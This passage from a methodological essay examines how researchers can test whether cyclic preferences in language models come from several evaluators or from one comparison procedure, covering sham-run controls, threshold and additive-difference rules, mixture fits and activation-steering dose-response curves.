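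The last control is a sham run, in which the hooks are in place but pass every activation on unchanged. This matters because software that supports hooks often computes a model's output slightly differently from ordinary software. Aamir and Bin Adil found that Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetitive loops in 13% of conversations in the hooked software, compared with under 1% in the ordinary software with identical weights. If they had compared an ablated model in the hooked software with an unmodified one in the ordinary software, they would have blamed the ablation for the loops. They avoided this by running both models in the hooked software.

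Numerical precision can have a similar effect. When Aamir and Bin Adil stored numbers with 16 bits instead of 32, the verdict changed for about one conversation in ten. Reversals at that rate would break many cycles and create new ones, so the precision has to be the same before and after the intervention.

A sham run should otherwise repeat the whole experiment, with the same questions, sampling and scoring. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar control, with about 2,500 trials per model under the same protocol but with steering switched off. If a sham run and the ordinary software produce different cycle counts, the researchers should measure the intervention's effect against the sham run.

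## Can a single evaluator produce cycles that a precise intervention removes?

An intervention can change exactly the component researchers targeted, leave the model's abilities intact and remove its cycles, even if the model had only one evaluator. This can happen when a single procedure for comparing options produces the cycles and the intervention alters one of that procedure's inputs or settings. Controls for damage and side effects won't reveal that it was a mistake to infer several evaluators, because the intervention causes no damage or side effects.

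### A rule with a threshold

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described an employer who cares far more about job applicants' intelligence than about their experience. Because intelligence tests are imprecise, the employer treats two applicants as equally intelligent unless their IQ scores differ by more than three points. If the employer treats them as equally intelligent, the more experienced one gets the job. This rule can produce cycles, even though it sounds sensible.

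Suppose a model follows a rule of this kind when it compares products:

| Option | Quality | Cheapness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 |

Quality decides if the two scores differ by at least 2, and otherwise cheapness decides. A beats B and B beats C on cheapness, because each pair differs by only 1 in quality. A and C differ by 2 in quality, so C beats A. Several small changes to the rule would remove this cycle:

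| Change | A or B | B or C | A or C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C | Cycle |
| Quality signal deleted | A | B | A | A, then B, then C |
| Threshold raised to 3 | A | B | A | A, then B, then C |
| Threshold lowered to 1 | B | C | C | C, then B, then A |
| Cheapness signal deleted | Tie | Tie | C | Cycle one time in four, if coin flips settle ties |

Deleting the quality signal produces exactly the result that the hypothesis of several evaluators predicts. The cycle disappears, and the residual ordering (the model's ranking after the intervention) is the cheapness ranking. But the model is still running the same procedure, with one fewer input. Lowering the threshold also restores transitivity, but it reverses the ranking. A team that lowered the threshold by accident might report that it had disabled a cheapness evaluator, although the cheapness signal is as strong as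 before.

Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, give a longer example with five gambles. The first offers a 50% chance of $100, and each of the others lowers the prize by another $4 and raises the chance of winning by another 4 percentage points. Someone who follows the threshold rule picks the better chance if the gap is large enough, and the bigger prize otherwise. The formula for wins gives the number of cycles among the ten triads:

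| Threshold, in percentage points | Cycles |
|---|---|
| 4 or less | 0 |
| Above 4, up to 8 | 3 |
| Above 8, up to 12 | 5 |
| Above 12, up to 16 | 3 |
| Above 16 | 0 |

Five options can form at most five cycles. So by changing one number, we can take this rule from a perfect ranking to the most cycles possible and then to the opposite ranking.

### Adding up differences

The threshold rule ignores some of the information in each comparison. Tversky also proposed an additive-difference model, in which every attribute counts every time:

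$$v(x,y) = \sum_i \phi_i(x_i - y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is option $x$'s score on attribute $i$, and the function $\phi_i$ turns a difference in scores into an advantage or disadvantage. Option $x$ beats option $y$ if $v(x,y)$ is positive.

If each $\phi_i$ only multiplies the difference by a fixed weight, $v$ is the difference between two totals, one for each option, so cycles are impossible. But Tversky proved that additive-difference choices stay transitive only in certain restricted cases, as *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) recounts.

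For the same three products, suppose a lead of $d$ in cheapness is worth $d$ points and a lead of $d$ in quality is worth $0.6d^2$ points, so that large differences in quality count disproportionately. A beats B by 1 point to 0.6, and B beats C by the same score. Between A and C, A's lead in cheapness is worth 2 points and C's lead in quality is worth 2.4, so C wins and the choices form a cycle.

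If an intervention lowers the weight on quality from 0.6 to 0.4, C's advantage over A falls to 1.6 points and the ranking becomes A, B, C. The cycle exists only when this weight is between 0.5 and 1. Quality still contributes to all three comparisons, so an intervention can remove a cycle without disabling any component or deleting any input.

More generally, one function $v(x,y)$ that takes both options at once can represent any set of strict choices, because we can set it to +1 where the model picks $x$ and −1 where it picks $y$. No pattern of choices therefore requires a second evaluator. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses functions of this type, which cover several economic theories of choice. A language model reads both options in the same prompt, so it could compute such a comparison without first scoring each option separately.

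The attributes' values don't have to change between comparisons either. *Sources of transitivity* (Muñoz 2022) discusses the philosopher Larry Temkin's choice of a fireplace for a new house. A basic fireplace seemed worth $800 and a better one another $300, but $1,100 seemed too much to spend on fireside comfort. Muñoz argues that the costs and comforts can stay fixed, and the way we combine them can produce the cycle. On the shard-theory account, by contrast, different comparisons activate different desires.

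### When an input counts as an evaluator

One could object that the threshold rule contains two evaluators, quality and cheapness. Quality decides only the choice between A and C, while cheapness, which ranks the three products in the opposite order, decides the other two choices. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2009) similarly describes Tversky's rule as several numerical criteria applied one after another.

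This reading makes evaluators too easy to find. A model that adds quality and cheapness into one total also has two signals, and either would rank the products if the other were missing. Nearly every choice that depends on two facts would then involve two evaluators, and the hypothesis would mean little more than that the model considers several attributes.

In the threshold rule, each signal is only a measurement. A separate step compares the quality difference with the threshold and selects the answer, and both signals depend on that step.

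It seems better to call an input an evaluator only if it could turn a ranking into a choice on its own, without the shared comparison step. Researchers who prefer the looser definition should say so before they run the experiment. But even the looser definition doesn't help when an intervention changes the threshold, because both signals remain.

### What choice frequencies can show

Tversky tested the threshold rule with gambles much like the five above. Eighteen Harvard students attended a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight who tended to pick the bigger prize when the chances were close and the better chance when they were far apart. They then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One of them described the rule almost exactly but, when asked, doubted that it might lead to intransitive choices.

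People don't always repeat their choices, so Tversky used a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. If a person chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they should choose A over C at least half the time. By Tversky's test, five of the eight students significantly violated this condition.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that someone can violate this condition even if every choice follows a ranking. They imagine a dissertation advisor who meets a student three times a week and always picks the venue closest to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking of the three venues changes from day to day. Over time she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

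The advisor has one criterion, distance, which produces three rankings because her location changes. So even if researchers proved that a model's choices came from several rankings, the model could still have a single evaluator whose inputs vary with the wording of the question or with chance.

Regenwetter and colleagues prefer to test the limit described earlier, that the probabilities of a cycle's three links add up to at most 2 under a mixture of rankings. The advisor's probabilities add up to exactly 2. In a near-certain cycle they add up to almost 3, so it must come from another mechanism, such as a threshold rule, additive differences or a vote among several evaluators on every question. The frequencies in such a cycle rule out random drawing, but they aren't enough to distinguish a vote from a single procedure.

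When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this limit to Tversky's data, only one of the eight students significantly exceeded it. (Iverson and Falmagne had earlier found a flaw in Tversky's statistics, and only one violation of weak stochastic transitivity survived the correction.) Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 new people and three sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 data sets significantly exceeded the limit, both from the same person. The other 52 each had between 0 and 55 cyclic triads out of 200, so counting cycles was a poor way to tell whether rankings could explain the choices.

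In a reply, Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, points out that staying within the limit doesn't prove that someone follows rankings. His examples include two people who each make all three choices in 100 rounds:

| Choices in a round | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 33 | 0 |
| B, then C, then A | 34 | 0 |
| C, then A, then B | 33 | 0 |
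| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| The opposite cycle | 0 | 34 |

Both people pick each link of the first cycle about two-thirds of the time, so their totals are almost the same (2.00 and 1.98). But the first person's choices never form a cycle within a round, while the second person's always do.

Birnbaum recommends looking at the pattern of choices within each round. This can work for people because their state of mind tends to persist. In Regenwetter and colleagues' data, 15 of the 18 people answered more similarly in rounds that were close together in time. But a language model that gets each question in a new conversation carries nothing over between questions. Its three answers are independent, so the pattern within a round adds no information to the frequencies. Asking all three questions in one conversation doesn't solve the problem, because the earlier answers can influence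 the later ones.

A single evaluator can also produce several rankings if one of its settings drifts. Birnbaum gives a formula that values each gamble by multiplying the prize by a weight that depends on the chance of winning. The formula produces four different rankings of five gambles as its one adjustable number falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and the last ranking is the reverse of the first.

Later studies haven't settled whether people's cycles are real. Birnbaum and Bahra tested 136 people on three sets of gambles with overlapping prizes and chances, so that a threshold inferred from one set could be used to predict choices in another. Only one person had cycles in two sets that a single threshold rule could explain, and that person failed another test of the rule. But Ranyard and colleagues found more support for cycles when they compared threshold and additive-difference models on Tversky's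 data and four replications. For about two thirds of the participants for whom the models made predictions, the best fit was a version of one of these models that violates weak stochastic transitivity. The additive-difference model fitted significantly better than the threshold model for about a fifth of all participants.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times to test whether noise caused the cycles. People tend to decide slowly when two options are close in value, which is also when noise is most likely to reverse a choice. If noise were the cause, at least one choice in each cycle should usually be slow. But all the choices were fast in 54% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in one existing data set and 90% in another. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues concluded from a stricter analysis that many violations can't come from rankings plus noise of any kind. In the most common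 violations, people accepted a series of small trade-offs and then reversed them all in one large step, much as in Temkin's fireplace example.

### Several orderings in seven language models

The most direct evidence for several orderings in language models comes from Chawla and colleagues, who gave seven open models four tasks with 50 items each, or 1,225 pairs per task. In two of the tasks, the models chose the funnier joke or the person a runaway car should kill. In the other two, which have right answers, they chose the city with more people or the isotope with the longer half-life.

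Their first test uses strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then

$$P(A \text{ over } C) \ge \max\big(P(A \text{ over } B),\ P(B \text{ over } C)\big)$$

Chawla and colleagues ordered the items in each triad by their average win rate, measured how far the probability on the left fell short, and averaged the shortfalls over all triads. They then simulated choices in which the probability of a win depended only on the gap between two items' average win rates. In nearly every combination of model and task, the observed average shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones, even with the wording and order of the questions held fixed.

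They conclude that no single ordering with noise can explain the choices. That follows only if the noise has the same distribution for every item, which they build into their definition. A model might know two cities well and a third hardly at all. Suppose its estimates of their size follow these normal distributions:

| City | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 |
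| B | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 4 |

If the model draws an estimate for each city and picks the larger, it picks A over B 92% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 69%. The strong condition requires at least 92% for A over C, so the model fails it badly. But all three rates are above 50%, so there is no majority cycle, and a single scale of size explains them all. Failing the strong condition is therefore weak evidence for several orderings and no evidence for several evaluators.

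Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. The probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}} + e^{\theta_{jk}}}\right]$$

The model uses ordering $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then flips a coin with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise tends to pick the item with the higher score $\theta$ in that ordering. The effective number of orderings is

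$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\Big)$$

This is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. An asterisk marks fits that did not converge well:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
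| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Average | 2.82 | 2.02 | 2.31 | 2.36 |

Both factual tasks needed more orderings on average than the jokes did, although they should need only one if the orderings were separate systems of value. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to "structured confusion", meaning persistent errors about particular items, such as DeepSeek-R1's mistake about Denver. They interpret the extra orderings in the moral task as plural values. But the same method produced both results, so a high count alone can't show whether a model has plural values or makes persistent mistakes.

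The counts also don't match the first test very well. In eight of the 28 cases, one ordering had nearly all the weight, yet the choices still failed the strong test. OLMo's choices about half-lives had one of the largest excess shortfalls in the study and an effective count of 1.00. The highest counts may also be less accurate, because the method reliably recovered up to four orderings from simulated data but did worse with five.

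The best evidence for the mixture of orderings is its success in predicting unseen comparisons. Chawla and colleagues set aside all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the missing answers, repeating this for each fifth. The mixture's advantage over a single ordering was largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and city populations.

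A mixture of orderings can also fit a model's choices better than a single ordering does, even when a single procedure made all the choices. Suppose the threshold rule makes a model pick A over B, B over C and C over A 98% of the time each. A single ordering of the kind that Chawla and colleagues fit gives every option the same score and predicts 50% for each pair, with a mean squared error of 0.23. A mixture of three orderings can predict 67% for each pair, which lowers the error to 0.10.

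None of this contradicts Chawla and colleagues, who say they are not claiming any mechanism. They acknowledge that no independent evidence confirms the orderings, and that noise correlated between comparisons could look like several orderings. They suggest studying the models' activations next.

### One axis for good and true

Some evidence from activations suggests shared machinery. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, had Qwen2.5-14B support or oppose 175 statements about values, such as whether abortion should be legal. They looked for the direction along which the model's activations varied most. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's choice. No other direction in the analysis had a correlation above 0.3.

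Steering along this direction also changed how the model rated the sentiment of news headlines. It shifted choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on choices between neutral words like "apple" and "banana". When Lu and colleagues steered the model against the right answer in factual tasks, it often invented reasons for the wrong one. For example, it argued that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" comes before "h". They call the direction the valence-assent axis, because it represents both what the model treats as good and what it accepts as true. Steering had similar effects in all eight models they tested, which had between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

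Lu and colleagues argue that this counts against separate modules for different kinds of judgment. They report, for example, a correlation of 0.995 between the value axis and an axis for simple facts about alphabetical order. But this correlation compares the positions of statements along the two axes, which may point in quite different directions. If true and false statements form two tight clusters, any two directions that separate the clusters will give a high correlation.

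The axis is consistent with the shared judging circuit of Feldhus and colleagues and the shared value axis of Che and Wu, but a shared axis doesn't imply a single evaluator. Several evaluators could each shift the activations along the same axis, and the resulting position would reflect only their combined verdict. In addition, most of the variation lies in other directions, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the axis may be part of a more complex, non-linear structure.

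The axis does not explain cycles either, since fixed positions on it would give a ranking without cycles. A model with real cycles must be doing something else, such as changing an option's position depending on which option it is compared with. Lu and colleagues mostly asked about single statements and did not count cycles.

Their result is also compatible with that of Chawla and colleagues. Like the advisor with one criterion and three locations, a model could have one axis for its verdicts and still show several orderings because the inputs to that axis vary.

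### Checks

Researchers who suspect a threshold should test both closely and widely spaced options before and after the intervention, because the intervention may only change which spacings produce cycles. Suppose it lowered the threshold for the three products from 2 to 1. The original cycle would disappear, but products with quality 0, 0.5 and 1 and cheapness 1, 0.5 and 0 would now form one.

Spacing matters for people too. Tversky gave three sets of gambles to 36 other students, and 13 students showed the circular pattern with the original set. Doubling the gaps between the chances of winning reduced this number to six, and shrinking the gaps between the prizes reduced it to eight.

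A simple majority vote among rankings behaves differently, because it depends only on the order of the options on each criterion. Moving the options closer together or further apart doesn't remove its cycles as long as those orders stay the same. The test is less useful if each evaluator's vote counts in proportion to the strength of its preference, since the combined result may look just like additive differences.

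Another check is to change something that both options share. Under a threshold rule or an additive-difference rule, an attribute on which two options are equal can't affect the choice between them. People often violate this when choosing between gambles. In one experiment that Birnbaum describes, 95% preferred a gamble with prizes of $4.25 and $3.25 to one with prizes of $7.25 and $1.25 when the chance of the larger prize was 5% in both. When that chance was 95% in both, only 7% preferred the first gamble. If a model's choices reverse in this way, neither rule in its simple form explains them. For the products, researchers could give both options the same delivery time and then change it.

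Finally, researchers can ask the model directly which product is cheaper and which has higher quality. If it answers both questions as well as before but no longer produces cycles, the intervention probably changed how the model combines the attributes. If it can no longer compare quality, it may have lost either an input or an evaluator. To find out which, researchers need to trace how the quality signal reaches the answer.

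## What can a dose-response curve rule out?

A dose-response curve shows how an outcome changes with the strength of an intervention. If researchers count cycles at many strengths, they can rule out explanations that predict a different curve. But a vote among several evaluators, a default rule and a single evaluator can all produce the same curve.

A result at one dose is weak evidence because the same intervention can have a very different effect at another. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered models towards or away from refusing requests and compared the effect in ordinary chat with the effect when the model worked as an agent with tools. In OLMo-2-7B, steering against refusal had 3.9 times as much effect on the agent as in chat at one dose, and 0.6 times as much at another. In all five comparisons that Pinto could score, the setting with the larger effect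 changed with the dose, so a single dose could have supported either conclusion.

At each dose, researchers should plot six things:

- the cyclic share
- the probability of each pairwise choice, so that they can see which choices reverse and which only weaken
- how often the model repeats its answer to the same question
- accuracy on factual comparisons in the same format
- the share of pairs on which the model picks the same position in both orders
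- the share of refusals and unreadable answers

Researchers should calculate the cyclic share over the same triads at every dose. Gupta and Gupta (2026) found in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* that letting the set of scored questions change with the intervention had created a false bump in a dose-response curve and made a 16-percentage-point effect look like 4 points.

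### What a weighted vote predicts

In Condorcet's example, criterion 1 ranks the options A, B, C, criterion 2 ranks them B, C, A, and criterion 3 ranks them C, A, B. If each criterion votes with its full weight on every pair, the margins are

$$\begin{aligned} A \text{ over } B &: \; w_1 + w_3 - w_2 \\ B \text{ over } C &: \; w_1 + w_2 - w_3 \\ C \text{ over } A &: \; w_2 + w_3 - w_1 \end{aligned}$$

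The choices form a cycle when all three margins are positive, which means

$$|w_2 - w_3| < w_1 < w_2 + w_3$$

(This is also the condition for three lengths to form a triangle.) Suppose criteria 2 and 3 each have a weight of 1, and an intervention changes only the weight of criterion 1:

| Weight of criterion 1 | A over B | B over C | C over A | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | C over A, and two ties |
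| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 | Cycle |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Cycle |
| 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | Cycle |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | A over B, B over C, and a tie |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | A, then B, then C |

The cycle persists while criterion 1's weight is strictly between 0 and 2. Removing 90% of criterion 1 therefore leaves the cycle in place, and removing all of it leaves two ties rather than a ranking. When the weight is above 2, only the choice between A and C reverses, so the model's choices match criterion 1's ranking.

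Now suppose criterion 2 has a weight of 1.2 and criterion 3 still has a weight of 1. The cycle ends once criterion 1's weight falls below 0.2, because the preference for A over B then reverses. The resulting ranking is B, C, A, which is the same as criterion 2's.

Ablation stops at zero, whereas steering can also overshoot it. Subtracting a large enough multiple of a direction could make criterion 1's weight negative, so that it counts against its own ranking. With the second set of weights, B over C also reverses once criterion 1's weight is below −0.2, and the ranking becomes C, B, A. None of the three criteria ranks the options this way, so a team that tested only this dose might wrongly infer a fourth evaluator.

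Nobody knows in advance how dose translates into weight. But if a higher dose always lowers the weight for criterion 1 and changes nothing else, the reversals must occur in a fixed order, and the preference for C over A can only get stronger. If that preference weakens or reverses, the assumption about the intervention is wrong. Researchers can detect this from the probabilities at low doses, long before any cycle disappears.

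Passing the test is less informative than failing it, because a single evaluator can also pass. Under the threshold rule, for example, it can lose its cycle through one reversed choice between A and C.

### What the rivals predict

Take the earlier example of 20 options with 57 cycles among 1,140 triads. Suppose that as the dose rises, a growing share of the model's answers comes from some other process. The table shows the expected number of cycles for three such processes:

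| Share of answers affected | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 57 | 157 | 228 | 271 | 283 | 285 |
| A default rule, such as length | 57 | 139 | 157 | 110 | 52 | 0 |
| Always the first option, with both orders shown and conflicting answers dropped | 57 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Random choices push the number of cycles up towards one quarter of all triads. Noise that mostly affects close choices does the same, but more slowly. Pokharel and colleagues analyse evenly spaced options where the log-odds of picking the better one grow with the distance between them. In a model of this kind, 20 options give about 7 cycles if the better of two neighbouring options wins 73% of the time, 82 if it wins 57% of the time, and 226 if it wins 52% of the time. A steady fall in the number of cycles is therefore good evidence against added noise, provided that the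 triads remain testable.

The default rule produces a hump. Suppose a random share $t$ of the answers follows a rule that has nothing to do with the model's original choices. The rule contradicts either one or two links of an existing cycle, with equal probability, so the cycle survives with probability

$$\frac{(1-t) + (1-t)^2}{2}$$

The mixture also creates new cycles. A triad that was transitive becomes cyclic with probability $t(1-t)/2$, because answers from the rule and answers from the original ranking can combine into a cycle. At $t = 0.9$ the model follows the rule on nearly every question but still has about as many cycles as it started with. The count then falls to zero as $t$ rises from 0.9 to 1. A team that tested only the strongest dose would see the count fall from 57 to zero and miss the rise in between.

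The hump may not appear if the rule adds to the model's preferences instead of replacing some of its answers. The rule then behaves like criterion 1 in the weighted vote and breaks a cycle once it outweighs the links that contradict it. A growing length rule and a growing moral criterion follow the same equations, so the cycle count can't distinguish them. Researchers would need the factual comparisons and the long and short versions of each option to tell them apart.

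A hump doesn't rule out several evaluators either. If criterion 1 starts with a weight of 3 and the other two have a weight of 1 each, the model's choices match criterion 1. Lowering that weight to 1 creates a cycle.

If a model answers by position, its curve depends on how the researchers order the options in each pair. A model that always picks the first option matches the coin-flip row if the order is random, and the default-rule row if the order follows a fixed list unrelated to the model's preferences. In the third row, the number of cyclic triads falls smoothly to zero only because triads are lost, and the cyclic share of the remaining triads stays at 5% on average.

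Real models can switch between these patterns without any intervention. For one set of moral violations in Wasson and colleagues' study, Llama 4's choices fitted a single ranking in one presentation order but contained a cycle in the other. A dose-response study should therefore plot the model's reliance on position as a separate curve.

### Smooth curves and sudden jumps

A smooth S-shaped curve can come from the arithmetic of steering, so it does not prove that the intervention gradually silenced an evaluator. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified language model in which each concept corresponds to a set of words. As the dose rises, the total probability of the target concept's words follows an S-shaped curve, while the probability of most individual words rises, peaks and then falls. Neither pattern requires competing evaluators.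 The paper also tests its predictions on eleven real language models.

Other studies find similar shapes. Xu and colleagues model the effect of steering on preference as a gain that decays at high doses. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the intended personality trait grew stronger at low doses and weaker at high ones, while the replies became less coherent and relevant throughout. Ong and colleagues found that most effects were nearly linear within a range where the text stayed fluent, with slight but real curvature.

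A sharp reversal can produce a smooth dose-response curve. Suppose the log-odds of each choice are three times its margin in the weighted vote, criteria 2 and 3 each have a weight of 1, and researchers ask about each pair once. The chance of seeing a cycle is 86% when criterion 1's weight is 1, 50% when it is 2, and 5% when it is 3. The majority choices switch from a cycle to a ranking at a weight of exactly 2, but the observed curve has no jump there. Averaging over many triads, each with its own switching point, smooths the curve further.

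A sudden jump doesn't identify the cause either. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes the space of activations as divided into basins. If steering moves an activation slightly, later layers tend to pull it back towards its original basin, but if it crosses a boundary, it can end up in a different one. A single evaluator's answer could therefore stay the same over several doses and then suddenly change.

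### A direction that controls almost every choice

Gilg and colleagues provide the clearest dose-response curve for pairwise choice. They steered Gemma-3-27B along a direction that predicts how much the model favours a task. On new tasks, predicted scores correlated with actual scores at about 0.87.

Raising the dose from −0.06 to +0.06 of the typical activation size increased the probability of choosing the steered task from about 0.01 to about 0.99, while a matched random direction had no effect. The researchers ran each of the 150 pairs in both orders and steered towards each position, so a simple habit of picking the first task couldn't explain the result.

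Steering could also make Gemma choose a helpful task over a harmful one even when the researchers had instructed it to act as an evil character. The effect was about half as large when they applied steering to only one task in each pair.

This is impressive control, and it is the reason why such a direction would be a poor tool for testing what caused a cycle. Let $m(x,y)$ be the model's log-odds of choosing $x$ over $y$ without steering. If researchers boost each option by its own amount $s$, and the boosts simply add to the log-odds, the steered choice depends on

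$$m(x,y) + s_x - s_y$$

Once the difference in boosts is larger than the original preference $m$ for every pair, the model always chooses the option with the larger boost. The boosts are numbers, so these choices form a ranking whether $m$ came from several evaluators, a threshold, position bias or noise.

Suppose a model prefers A over B, B over C and C over A, each with log-odds of 2, so it picks the preferred option 88% of the time. The researchers boost A by $s$, leave B alone and lower C by $s$. The log-odds of C over A fall to $2 - 2s$, and the cycle ends when $s$ passes 1, leaving the ranking A, B, C. If they instead lower A and boost C, the cycle ends when $s$ passes 2, leaving the ranking C, B, A. Which ranking they get therefore depends only on which set of boosts they used.

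The effect Gilg and colleagues found was probably large enough to remove cycles, though they didn't try to do so. A probability of 0.99 corresponds to log-odds of 4.6. If the most and least boosted options differ by that much, $s$ is 2.3, which would impose both rankings in this example.

This argument applies to experiments that boost the options by different amounts. If researchers add the same direction to every token, the boosts cancel in the formula, but the intervention can still impose a ranking by making one criterion dominate, as Che and Wu's value-conflict steering suggests. In both kinds of experiment, removing the direction is a separate test, and it hardly changed Gemma's choices.

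The curve also depends on the model and the layer. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the fitted direction predicted task scores even better than in Gemma, but the difference between positive and negative steering was only about 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Raising the maximum dose to 2.0 didn't increase the difference. This was a pilot with ten pairs, so the estimate is rough.

An earlier report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found that steering shifted Gemma's choices by only about 17 percentage points, even on pairs where the model had no firm preference. That experiment used a direction fitted at a later layer. Gilg and colleagues then found that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26, which probably explains much of the difference. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because the researchers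 may have steered at the wrong layer.

### How side effects grow with dose

The side effects that Yang and colleagues measured generally grew as steering became more effective. Recent work follows this growth dose by dose. Gupta and Gupta steered Qwen2.5-1.5B to trust a passage in the prompt when it contradicted what the model had memorised. They also measured divergence, which is zero if steering leaves the probabilities of the next token unchanged and grows as the probabilities move apart:

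| Dose | Answers that follow the passage | Divergence, target direction | Divergence, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 56.9% | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| 30 | 58.4% | 0.170 | 0.095 |
| 40 | 56.2% | 0.303 | 0.181 |

Random directions caused more than half as much divergence as the target direction, although they didn't make the model follow the passage more often. Much of the divergence would therefore occur with any push of this size. The researchers used a limit of 0.1 from earlier work, which excludes the dose with the largest effect. The limit made little difference here, because the gap between 58.4% and 56.9% is two answers out of 137.

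Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both in their normal form and with their weights compressed to fewer bits. They steered the models toward longer or shorter reasoning and checked their accuracy on school maths problems. When steered toward longer reasoning, the models wrote gradually more as the dose rose, until they ran on to the token limit. Steering toward shorter reasoning had almost no gradual phase. Output fell by 12% to 30% at best, and at higher doses the models produced nothing. Compression had little effect on this pattern.

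The doses at which the models stayed reliable differed greatly:

| Model | Reliable range | Typical size of an activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −40 to +40 | 267 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −200 to +200 | 403 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6 to +8 | 9.4 |
| Mistral-7B | −4 to +4 | 10.4 |

Dividing each model's dose limit by the size of its activations doesn't remove the differences between models. Qwen's limit is about 15% of its typical activation, and Gemma's is about 50%. A dose that was safe for the model in one published study may therefore be far too strong for another.

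Steering also reduced maths accuracy much more near the point of collapse. Bhandari and Wade estimated the loss in accuracy at the dose that produced a chosen change in length. The average loss was 8 percentage points when fewer than 5% of outputs failed at the tested doses on either side, and 53 points when at least 30% failed at one of them. To avoid this, they excluded doses with a failure rate above 10% before choosing the comparison dose.

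Their study also shows that an accuracy test can miss the damage. They applied steering only at the last token position, so a long maths answer was steered again at every new token, while a one-letter answer was steered once. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed flat at every dose, but fell from 80% to 36% when they steered all token positions. The factual comparisons in a cycle experiment should therefore be steered at exactly the same positions as the preference questions.

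Doses high enough to break down a model's output can distort the whole fitted curve. In one of Pinto's cases, the effect on the agent rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30, then fell to about zero at 43 because the model's output had broken down. A curve fitted to all the doses suggested that the agent needed about 20 units more steering than the chat model to reach half the effect, while the observed points suggested about 4 units less. Pinto excluded this case from the conclusions.

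### Fixing the range before counting cycles

Researchers who choose the dose range after seeing the cycle counts can stop at whichever dose gives the best result. Gilg and colleagues disclose that they chose to end their range at 0.06 after looking at the main results, partly because the text became less coherent at higher doses. About 90% of the outputs were still coherent at 0.10. Their effect is so large that the endpoint hardly matters, but a cycle count can depend on one reversed choice at the last dose.

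Ong and colleagues set the range separately for each direction before measuring side effects. They used the widest range in which no sampled text became too repetitive or rose more than 20% in perplexity under the unsteered model. In Gemma-3-4B, the limits varied from 0.008 to 0.06 between directions, so a single limit would have been too high for some and needlessly low for others. Three directions still exceeded limits that the researchers measured later.

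Fluency isn't a sufficient test when the model answers with one letter. A suitable rule for the cycle experiment would be:

1. Set aside factual comparisons and unrelated prompts for calibration. Include no options from the cycle experiment.
2. Raise the dose in small steps, separately for positive and negative steering, and use the same prompt format, token positions and numerical precision as in the main experiment.
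3. Stop at the first dose where more than 5% of answers are unreadable, accuracy has fallen by more than 3 percentage points, the share of pairs decided by position has risen by more than 5 points, or divergence on the unrelated prompts exceeds 0.1. The previous dose is the limit, even if a higher dose happens to pass.
4. Choose at least five doses below the limit, with the largest at least four times the smallest, and add a dose of zero.
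5. Record the doses, the limits and the main comparison, and only then count cycles.

The exact cut-offs are a matter of judgment, but the researchers have to choose them before the count. They also need enough calibration questions to detect the changes. With 400 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2 points, so a real loss of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. With 2,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.9 points.

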